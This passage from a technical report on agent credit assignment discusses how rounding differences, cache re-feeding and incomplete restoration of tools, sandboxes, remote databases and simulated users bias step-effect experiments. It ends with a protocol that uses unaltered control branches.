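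*CoRun* (2026) instead pads the work to fixed shapes so that most ordinary kernels keep adding numbers in the same order. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* still describes its batch-invariant mode as a beta feature. These guarantees also apply only within a fixed set-up, so a replay on a different type of processor may not match the original run.

### Matteson's three passes

Rounding might still not matter for credit assignment, because averaging over thousands of rollouts could cancel its effect. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) tested this on single tokens. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 40 grade-school math problems from GSM8K. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem at temperature 0.7, and Matteson selected tokens where the most probable choice was less than about 2.7 times as probable as the runner-up. A token's credit was the success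 rate of K continuations that kept it minus the success rate of K continuations that replaced it with the best alternative, with K = 4 in the main setting.

Matteson measured each token's credit in three passes, all with the same random seeds:

- The **exact pass** continued from the key-value cache that the model had built while writing the solution.
- The **replica pass** submitted the same requests again, with the cache still in place.
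- The **re-feed pass** cleared the cache and rebuilt it from the tokens.

The replica pass provides the *replica floor*, the rate at which two nominally identical repetitions of a measurement disagree. The floor is above zero because slightly more text is already in the cache for the second set of requests, so the software groups the work differently.

Two estimates disagreed if they had different signs, with zero counted as a separate category. Matteson calculated the disagreement rate over tokens whose credit was non-zero in at least one pass, which gave 636 tokens in the main setting. The re-feed pass disagreed with the exact pass on 33.8% of them, compared with a floor of 15.1%.

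| Setting | Disagreement after re-feeding | Replica floor | Overlap of selected tokens: re-feed / replica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, K = 4 | 33.8% | 15.1% | 0.68 / 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, K = 8 | 35.7% | 10.4% | 0.68 / 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, K = 16 | 36.8% | 23.0% | 0.90 / 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, greedy, K = 1 | 40.2% | 13.8% | 0.59 / 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained with GRPO, K = 4 | 35.4% | 9.1% | 0.66 / 0.88 |
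| Phi-4-mini, K = 4 | 48.6% | 20.8% | 0.34 / 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, batch-invariant, K = 4 | 0% | 0% | 1.00 / 1.00 |

Most disagreements were between zero and a small positive or negative value. With K = 4, a single changed rollout moves the estimate by 0.25, enough to turn a zero into an apparent effect. Estimates switched between positive and negative at 3.9% of tokens after re-feeding and 1.1% in the replica pass. The average change from re-feeding was −0.011, with an interval from −0.029 to 0.006, so there was no clear bias towards higher or lower credit.

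The last column concerns methods that pick out "critical" tokens. Matteson selected the tokens whose credit was at least 0.5 in absolute value, and measured overlap as the number selected in both passes divided by the number selected in at least one. Re-feeding had an overlap of 0.68 with the exact pass in the main setting, and the replica pass had 0.84. Whenever the selections differed, at least one of the two estimates was within 1/K of the cut-off.

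The most convincing evidence comes from the run with batch-invariant kernels, where all three passes gave identical credits for all 395 tokens tested, including the 106 with a non-zero credit. A fault in the measuring code is therefore unlikely to explain the disagreement elsewhere. Numerical differences seem to be the cause, at least in the setting where Matteson tried these kernels.

The size of the effect is less certain. The study is a single-author preprint that used small models, one kind of problem and one type of processor. It examined only closely contested tokens near the boundaries of cache blocks, so the rates don't apply to tokens in general or to whole tool calls. Matteson's counting method also raises the main figure, because re-feeding can turn a zero credit into a non-zero one and so add a token to the count. Counting only tokens with a non-zero credit in the exact pass lowers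 the excess over the floor from 18.7 to 11.7 percentage points.

Re-feeding also changed how the software grouped the later work, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that change from the effect of the rebuilt cache. Matteson develops software for saving exact model states and discloses this as a conflict of interest, but the paper's preferred solution is batch-invariant kernels, which other people developed.

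### How often would fresh seeds disagree?

The three passes use the same seeds, so without rounding differences they would be identical. This makes the comparison sensitive, but it may also make re-feeding look worse than it is. An investigator would normally draw new random numbers for each set of rollouts, and two such sets often disagree when K is small. Matteson doesn't report a pass with fresh seeds or a comparison of two re-fed sets.

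To estimate roughly what fresh seeds would do, suppose continuations succeed 80% of the time with either token. With K = 4, the estimated credit is then zero 36% of the time, positive 32% and negative 32%. Two independent estimates would disagree in about 70% of the cases that count under Matteson's rule.

| True success rates with the two tokens | Disagreement with fresh seeds, K = 4 |
|---|---|
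| 80% and 80% | 70% |
| 90% and 70% | 55% |
| 90% and 50% | 29% |

Estimates from fresh seeds would therefore probably disagree more often than the re-fed estimates did, unless the typical token in the sample changed the success rate by more than about 35 percentage points. This suggests that re-feeding partly breaks the pairing of random draws, because a rounding difference changes one token and the two continuations then diverge. The re-fed estimate is a different draw from almost the same distribution, so it need not be less accurate than the exact one.

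Re-feeding the text may still introduce some error. It changed the log-probability of the first token by at most 0.048 at nine in ten of the tested tokens, or about 5% in relative probability. An average error near zero could also result from real shifts at individual tokens that cancel across the sample. Comparing several hundred fresh rollouts from the exact state with as many from the re-fed state, at the same tokens, would settle this. For comparison, sampling noise alone gives an estimate with K = 4 a standard error of about 0.28 when success rates are near 80%.

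Greedy decoding has no sampling noise, so the 40.2% disagreement in that setting comes entirely from numerical differences. Rounding could therefore account for some of the outcomes that changed when Mukhopadhyay and colleagues deleted retrieved documents at temperature 0.

### Choosing how to restore the state

Re-feeding the tokens is good enough when an investigator averages many rollouts, as in value estimates for training or comparisons between kinds of sentence. Both branches should start from re-fed tokens, so that any small shift in the probabilities is likely to affect them similarly. Running more rollouts will usually improve such an estimate far more than copying the cache exactly.

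Re-feeding the text is not good enough when an investigator replays a run with the same seed, changes one word and attributes any difference to that word. That design needs batch-invariant kernels, or at least a control that replays the run without the change. Sharing random numbers between branches also saves fewer rollouts after re-feeding, because the continuations diverge sooner.

Selecting single tokens is unreliable for both reasons. Re-feeding changes which tokens are selected, but even the replica pass reproduced the selection imperfectly, and fresh seeds would probably reproduce it less well. Exact restoration alone would make the selection repeatable but would not make it correct, so the selected tokens still need fresh rollouts.

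Some researchers may have used the exact cache without realizing it. If prefix caching is on and the rollouts run in the same session as the original, the software can reuse the old cache. Matteson recommends reporting a replica floor in every study, which takes one extra batch. Repeating the measurement with fresh seeds would also show how much the estimates vary because of sampling.

### Hosted models

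These remedies require control over the inference software, which an investigator usually lacks when a company hosts the model. The batch then varies with other customers' requests, and Shah notes that some frontier models may not even accept a temperature setting. Hugging Face points out that some companies' interfaces accept only messages, not tokens. According to Microsoft's documentation for its agent-training software Agent-lightning, OpenAI's public interface returns log-probabilities but no token IDs.

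Other options vary by provider and model, so an investigator has to check the current documentation before designing the experiment. An interface that accepts only complete messages allows branching between an agent's turns but not in the middle of a sentence. If the provider withholds the model's reasoning or returns only a summary, the visible text is not the full prefix, so the investigator can resample a whole turn but can't test one sentence of the reasoning behind it.

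The lack of a fixed seed is less serious, since it only prevents exact repetition and shared random numbers. A change to the model between the original run and the replay is harder to deal with, because the rollouts then measure the step's effect under a different policy. Using a dated version of the model, where the provider offers one, reduces this risk. Alternating between the two branches, instead of finishing one before starting the other, keeps an update from affecting only one of them. Shah's software also reports how often the model repeats its recorded actions on replay, and a sudden fall in that rate would suggest that something has changed.

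## Restoring tools and environments

If the agent has changed anything outside its own text, restoring the run requires restoring those changes as well as the exact model. In the date bug example, the agent has already edited the old file by the start of step 9. If an investigator re-feeds the history up to that point but starts from a fresh copy of the project, the edit is missing. The agent then tests the uncorrected code even though the correction appears in its history, and it may spend the rest of the rollout on a contradiction that wasn't in the original run.

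Graviet and Shah (2026), in *Returning to Development States*, examined how much of a machine's state must be restored for a new agent to finish a task. They built a repair task in which part of the agent's progress was in a database outside the project's version-controlled files. They saved the machine partway through and gave new agents 200,000 tokens to finish. None of the five agents that started clean succeeded, nor did any of the five given only the saved code changes. Four of the five given a full copy of the machine succeeded. This result was nearly certain in advance because the final test required the database. The first author also works for Daytona, the company whose sandboxes they used. On another task, where the progress was in ordinary files, restoring the changed files or repeating the logged commands worked on all four attempts.

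Their main comparison shows the opposite problem, where the environment is restored without the conversation. Agents that continued from snapshots succeeded in 6 of 25 runs, while agents that started again with the same total budget succeeded in 17 of 25. The continuing agents did worse partly because they did not receive the earlier conversation. One of them used about 190,000 tokens over 26 steps, whereas a successful fresh attempt used about 90,000 over 11. A step-effect experiment therefore has to restore the conversation and the environment to the same moment.

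### How hidden state can reverse an effect

In the busy-server example from the start of the report, the same logs fit two opposite effects because they omit the server's state. The table sets out the two worlds behind Zhang's proof, with 1 for success and 0 for failure:

| Server | Tool in the logs | World 1: A | World 1: B | World 2: A | World 2: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
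| Idle | B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In world 1, A beats B by 1 when the server is busy and by 0 when it is idle, so its average effect is +0.5. In world 2, the difference is 0 when the server is busy and −1 when it is idle, so the average is −0.5. The two worlds differ only in how A would have done on an idle server and B on a busy one, and the routing software never produces either combination.

An investigator could settle the matter by running both tools on a busy server and again on an idle one. Re-feeding the text does not restore the server's load. Suppose the recorded run used A on a busy server, and the investigator re-runs both branches at night, when the server is idle. In world 1, A's effect in the recorded situation was 1, but the re-run gives 0. In world 2, it was 0, but the re-run gives −1. Both results are correct for an idle server but 1 too low for the recorded run.

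### Four ways back to a step

Investigators can bring back an agent's surroundings in four ways, each with its own weak point:

| Method | What it restores | Where it breaks | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-executing the logged actions | Whatever the same commands produce now | Commands with changing results, and actions that must not happen twice | The state drifts away from the text, especially at late steps |
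| Restoring a snapshot | Files, sometimes also processes and memory | Anything outside the snapshot | Steps that act on the outside world look unimportant |
| Serving recorded responses | What the agent read, but not the environment | The first request that is not in the log | Usually favours the recorded step or hides its effect |
| Simulating the tool | A program's or model's version of the response | Wherever the simulation is wrong | The effect holds for the simulator |

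Re-executing the logged commands needs no special software, and the investigator can compare each new output with the logged one. If an installation command now fetches a newer package, the comparison may show the difference immediately. But the method is slow for late steps because it repeats everything before them, and rerunning a command that issued a refund would issue a second refund.

Restoring a snapshot avoids repeating the prefix, but a snapshot of the agent's own machine doesn't reset remote systems. Suppose the recorded agent created a customer record in a remote database at step 6. That record will still be there after the restore. If an alternative to step 6 doesn't create the record, the agent will still find the original one later, so step 6 will appear to have been unnecessary.

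Recorded responses work well for the prefix, which both branches share. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (*AgentRewind*, 2026) take the earlier model outputs and tool results from the log and separately restore the agent's working folder. No earlier action runs again, so an email, for example, is not sent twice. They say their system cannot undo network requests, calls to external services or changes to programs running outside that folder.

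After the altered step, the agent soon makes tool calls that have no recorded response. In the earlier tool example, A succeeds 80% of the time, a redraw picks A 70% of the time, and the effect of A against a redraw is 0.15. Suppose the log covers every call the agent makes after A and none that it makes after B. If the investigator counts missing responses as failures, the redraws appear to succeed only 56% of the time and the estimated effect of A rises to 0.24. If the investigator discards those rollouts, only redraws that repeated A remain, and the estimated effect falls to zero. Returning the most similar recorded response is no safer, because a recorded order status, for example, may reflect a refund that the altered branch never issued.

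A simulated tool can answer new requests. If it is a program with its own database, as in many customer-service tests, its answers can stay consistent with the agent's actions. A language model that invents the responses may contradict itself or make a bad action succeed. Zhang counts such simulations as proxies, like judges' scores, and recommends comparing them with real restoration on some of the same steps. This comparison is unnecessary for an agent that will only ever run with the simulator.

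### Snapshot systems and their coverage

A snapshot has to include memory as well as files if programs keep running between the agent's turns. A program may hold a file's contents in memory, so restoring only the file leaves the program working from an outdated version. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore saves files and memory together, between the agent's actions.

Their system is fast because it saves only what has changed. In their tests on software repair, a typical step altered about 12% of the process memory and 0.005% of the file data. DeltaBox freezes the existing files and writes later changes to a new layer, and it keeps a frozen copy of the process from which it can start others. They compared it with two other sandbox systems, CubeSandbox and E2B, and with a method that copies the files, restarts the agent's software and repeats its actions:

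| Method | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| Copying files and repeating actions | not reported | 14.2 s |

DeltaBox saves while the agent waits for the model, so saving causes no visible delay. Restoring takes 9.29 ms if DeltaBox has discarded the frozen process to free memory. In the last row, repeating earlier actions takes about half of the 14.2 seconds, and copying files takes only 4%.

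An experiment with 20 rollouts from each of 64 turns needs 1,280 restorations. Repeating the actions would take about five hours at that speed, while E2B would take nine minutes and DeltaBox two seconds. Model calls will usually take much longer than nine minutes in total, so coverage probably matters more than speed when choosing between snapshot systems.

DeltaBox's branches have separate processes and separate copies of the task's project folder, but they share the operating system's kernel, a network proxy and all files outside that folder. If one branch installs a package outside the folder, it could change the results of the others.

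In *TimeTravelContainer*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copy a whole running container, including its processes, memory, files and internal network connections. Their software, from NVIDIA, needs neither administrator rights nor a modified operating system. They tested it on chip-design programs, which take a long time to load. Creating a usable copy of one session took 1.03 seconds, compared with 86.5 seconds for saving and reloading it. For a larger design, the times were 3.01 and 185.7 seconds. The copies share memory until one changes it, so six copies of the smaller design used 12.2 GB after diverging, compared with 27.9 GB for six independent copies.

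In correctness tests on a second design program, copied sessions produced the same layouts, error reports and verdicts on repairs as newly launched ones. The tests replayed fixed tool commands without a language model, which is a good way to find restoration errors because the model's randomness cannot obscure them.

### SPROUT's rule for branching points

Software tasks allow a simpler snapshot if no process keeps running between turns. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs every command to completion and forbids background processes. Everything that will matter later is therefore on disk by the end of a turn, so the method saves the full disk and can ignore memory. Under these rules, an agent cannot start a server in one turn and test it in the next.

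They branch only at *eligible boundaries* between turns. A boundary is eligible if two conditions hold:

- The software saved the disk after all the tool calls in the preceding turn had finished.
- It can recover the conversation up to and including the results of those calls.

One turn may contain several tool calls, but SPROUT never branches between them. The model wrote all of them before seeing any result, so no point in its conversation matches the environment's state when only some of the calls have run. An investigator can still alter the second of three calls, but has to treat the whole turn as the altered step.

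Liu and colleagues used these branches to train Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters. Each training group contained two attempts from the start of a task and three branches from each of those attempts. The table shows success rates on three software benchmarks:

| Training | SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7% | 37.2% | 49.4% | |
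| GRPO | 74.5% | 33.6% | 39.3% | 3.77 hours |
| SPROUT | 84.3% | 40.7% | 64.0% | 2.28 hours |

Ordinary GRPO made the model worse on two of the three benchmarks, while SPROUT improved it on all three and took 40% less time per step. SPROUT doesn't calculate step effects, so these results don't show that crediting individual steps helped. When both initial attempts fail, the model also reviews them alongside the test results and writes the first turn of each branch.

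That guidance seems to matter more than the restoration itself. In a separate test without training, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 42.5% of the DeepSWE tasks in a single attempt, 49.6% with unguided branches added, and 85.8% with guided branches added. The guided version also ran more branches, 325 compared with 183, so the comparison is not exact.

AgentRewind adds a summary of the failed attempt to the restored conversation, which is sensible for finishing a task. In an experiment, the summary would give the altered branch information that the kept branch lacks, and the result would combine the effect of the step with the effect of the summary. Anyone who uses a recovery system to measure step effects therefore has to switch off this kind of help.

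### Undoing changes in remote services

Snapshots of the agent's machine do not cover a database that another company runs. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places a proxy between the agent and such services. Before the agent changes a database, the proxy records the affected rows, and afterwards it records which rows are new. To return to an earlier point, the proxy undoes the changes in reverse order, and the system then restores the local files and processes. The proxy rejects any request it cannot make reversible.

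The overhead was about 3% of the total time on 50 database tasks. But the prototype supports only SQL databases and assumes that nobody else is changing the same data. If another user edits a row in the meantime, restoring its old contents could erase that edit. Reversal also restores only what the proxy recorded. A counter that numbers new orders may not return to its earlier value, and notifications the service has already sent cannot be undone.

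Two branches cannot safely use such a database at the same time, because both would write to the same tables. Planarian therefore blocks additional branches from any service that supports only reversal. An investigator would have to run the rollouts one after another and undo each before starting the next. Databases that can branch their own data, such as Neon and Dolt, avoid this restriction.

### The agent's choice and the tool's luck

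A tool may give a different answer from the one in the log even if it was restored correctly, because some tools are random. Suppose the value before a tool call is 0.5. The call is equally likely to return a useful result, after which the agent succeeds 90% of the time, or a poor one, after which it succeeds 30% of the time. The expected outcome after choosing the call is 0.6, so choosing the call raises the value by 0.1.

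If the recorded run received the useful result and the investigator starts the rollouts after it, the apparent effect is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. This figure has two parts:

0.4 = (0.6 − 0.5) + (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.1 for the action + 0.3 for luck

After the poor result, the same calculation gives −0.2, which is 0.1 for the action and −0.3 for luck. The agent made the same choice in both cases. To measure that choice, the investigator has to keep the action and run the tool again in every rollout, so that the estimate averages over the tool's answers. Starting rollouts after the recorded result is correct only if the step being measured includes what the tool returned.

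This reduces the saving from the shared rollouts described earlier. Subtracting the averages at neighbouring steps gives the action's own effect when tools are deterministic, but with the random tool in this example it gives 0.4 or −0.2. Isolating the action's effect then requires another set of rollouts, starting after the agent has chosen the call but before the tool returns a result.

More rollouts from a single tool result do not solve the problem. With 20 rollouts, the standard error for the value of the action depends heavily on how many separate tool results they use:

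| Tool results | Rollouts from each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.31 |

With only one tool result, the error stays near 0.30 however many rollouts follow it.

A snapshot that includes memory can create this situation by accident. If a program in the sandbox has already started its random number generator, every restored copy begins with the generator in the same state, so all 20 rollouts may receive the same "random" answer. Reseeding the generator after each restoration prevents this, but the investigator has to know the generator exists.

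### Changed websites, clocks and quotas

A website that has changed since the original run poses a different problem from a tool whose output varies randomly. Repeating a search 20 times at the original moment would have averaged over the search engine's randomness, but it would never have returned a page published a month later. Running both branches today gives a fair estimate of the step's effect in today's environment, though not in the one the recorded agent faced. The worst design uses an old recording for one branch and the live site for the other, because the difference between them then includes the effect of everything that changed in between.

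A restored machine may also hold logins that have since expired. If a login was valid for an hour and the machine is restored the next day, both branches may fail, which may hide a real effect. The investigator can set the sandbox's clock back, which helps with local programs that check the date, but remote servers will still use the current time, and some will reject a connection from a machine whose clock is wrong.

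Usage limits can create a false effect. Suppose a service allows 100 requests, each rollout needs four, and any rollout that runs out of requests fails. Otherwise, both branches succeed 60% of the time. If the investigator runs 20 rollouts of the kept branch first, those rollouts use 80 requests and leave enough for only five of the 20 rollouts in the altered branch. The expected success rates are then 60% for the kept branch and 15% for the altered branch, an apparent effect of 45 percentage points.

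Alternating between the branches would divide the 25 rollouts that the request limit allows almost equally, giving expected rates of 39% and 36%. Choosing at random which branch goes first would remove the remaining difference on average. But 15 of the 40 rollouts would still fail for lack of requests, which would shrink the measured size of any real effect, so it is better to stay within the limit.

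Branches can interfere with each other in less obvious ways. If two branches share a customer account, one may cancel an order that the other is trying to change. If 20 branches compile software on one machine, slow commands that would have finished in the original run may time out. Separate test accounts and a cap on simultaneous rollouts prevent most of this interference.

### Irreversible actions and simulated users

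Some actions should not happen in an experiment. Twenty rollouts from just before the refund decision in the customer-support example could issue twenty refunds. Dong and colleagues note that changes to remote systems need cooperation from outside the sandbox, such as reversible transactions, delayed outputs or actions that compensate for the original change.

These precautions can alter the agent's behaviour. If its email is held in a queue, the agent will not receive a reply, and if the software rejects its request, the agent will see an error message that the real service would not have sent. If one branch attempts such actions more often than the other, the precaution affects that branch more. An investigator can also end the rollout when the agent attempts the refund and score the attempt. This is enough to test whether a step makes refunds more likely, but it cannot show whether the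 agent would have noticed its mistake afterwards.

A human customer cannot return to an earlier state either, so researchers often use a language model instead. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) describes a method that saves a snapshot before each user turn. The snapshot contains the conversation, the agent's state, the tools' data, the simulated user's context and the random seed. A language model chooses a turn and writes three alternative replies, and the test continues from the one least similar to the original.

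This method found more failures for the same amount of computation, 16.2 per 100,000 agent tokens compared with 13.6 for complete conversations. Because it deliberately selects unusual replies at sensitive points, its failure rate does not estimate how often the agent fails with ordinary users. To measure the effect of an agent's step, an investigator would instead restore the simulated user in both branches and let it reply normally.

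The simulated user can also make mistakes. Nakash and colleagues had a model judge whether user messages in more than 700 airline conversations matched the purpose of the task. It found a mismatch in 25% of the alternative messages and 28% of the original ones. With either set of messages, an agent may fail because the simulated customer asked for the wrong thing. Replacing the simulator with a newer model between the original run and the experiment would also change the environment, much as updating a website does.

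### A protocol with unaltered controls

No method restores everything, so an experiment has to measure how well its own restoration works. It can do this by running unaltered branches through the same procedure as the altered ones. When Guo and colleagues tested Planarian on video games, they included a control in which the software took snapshots after each game step but never restored them, because snapshots can affect a game's timing. An agent scored higher with these snapshots than without them. If altered branches restored from snapshots had been compared with original runs that had no snapshots, that difference would have been attributed to the alteration.

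A workable protocol for an agent with tools is:

1. During the original run, save the conversation, the files and any running processes together after each turn. Reconstructing them later is much less reliable.
2. Restore a sample of steps and repeat the recorded actions without the model. Report how often the tool outputs match the log, apart from expected differences such as timestamps. If 60 out of 60 match, the true mismatch rate is probably below 5%.
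3. Compare the files and databases directly as well, since a difference in hidden state may not appear in the next output.
4. Let the agent continue from unaltered branches, use their average score as the baseline, and report how often they reproduce the original outcome. A low rate may only mean that the agent's own choices vary, which is why the test without the model has to come first.
5. Run the kept and altered branches in pairs, close together in time, with a random order within each pair.
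6. Compare the unaltered branches from the beginning of the experiment with those from the end. A clear difference suggests that the environment changed along the way.
7. State which parts of the environment came from a snapshot, a recording or a simulation, and which parts nobody restored.

For the date bug, the last item could be short: the project files and installed packages came from a snapshot, no background programs were running, the clock showed the current date, and the package server was live. A reader would then know that a failed installation in a rollout might be unrelated to the agent's choice of file.
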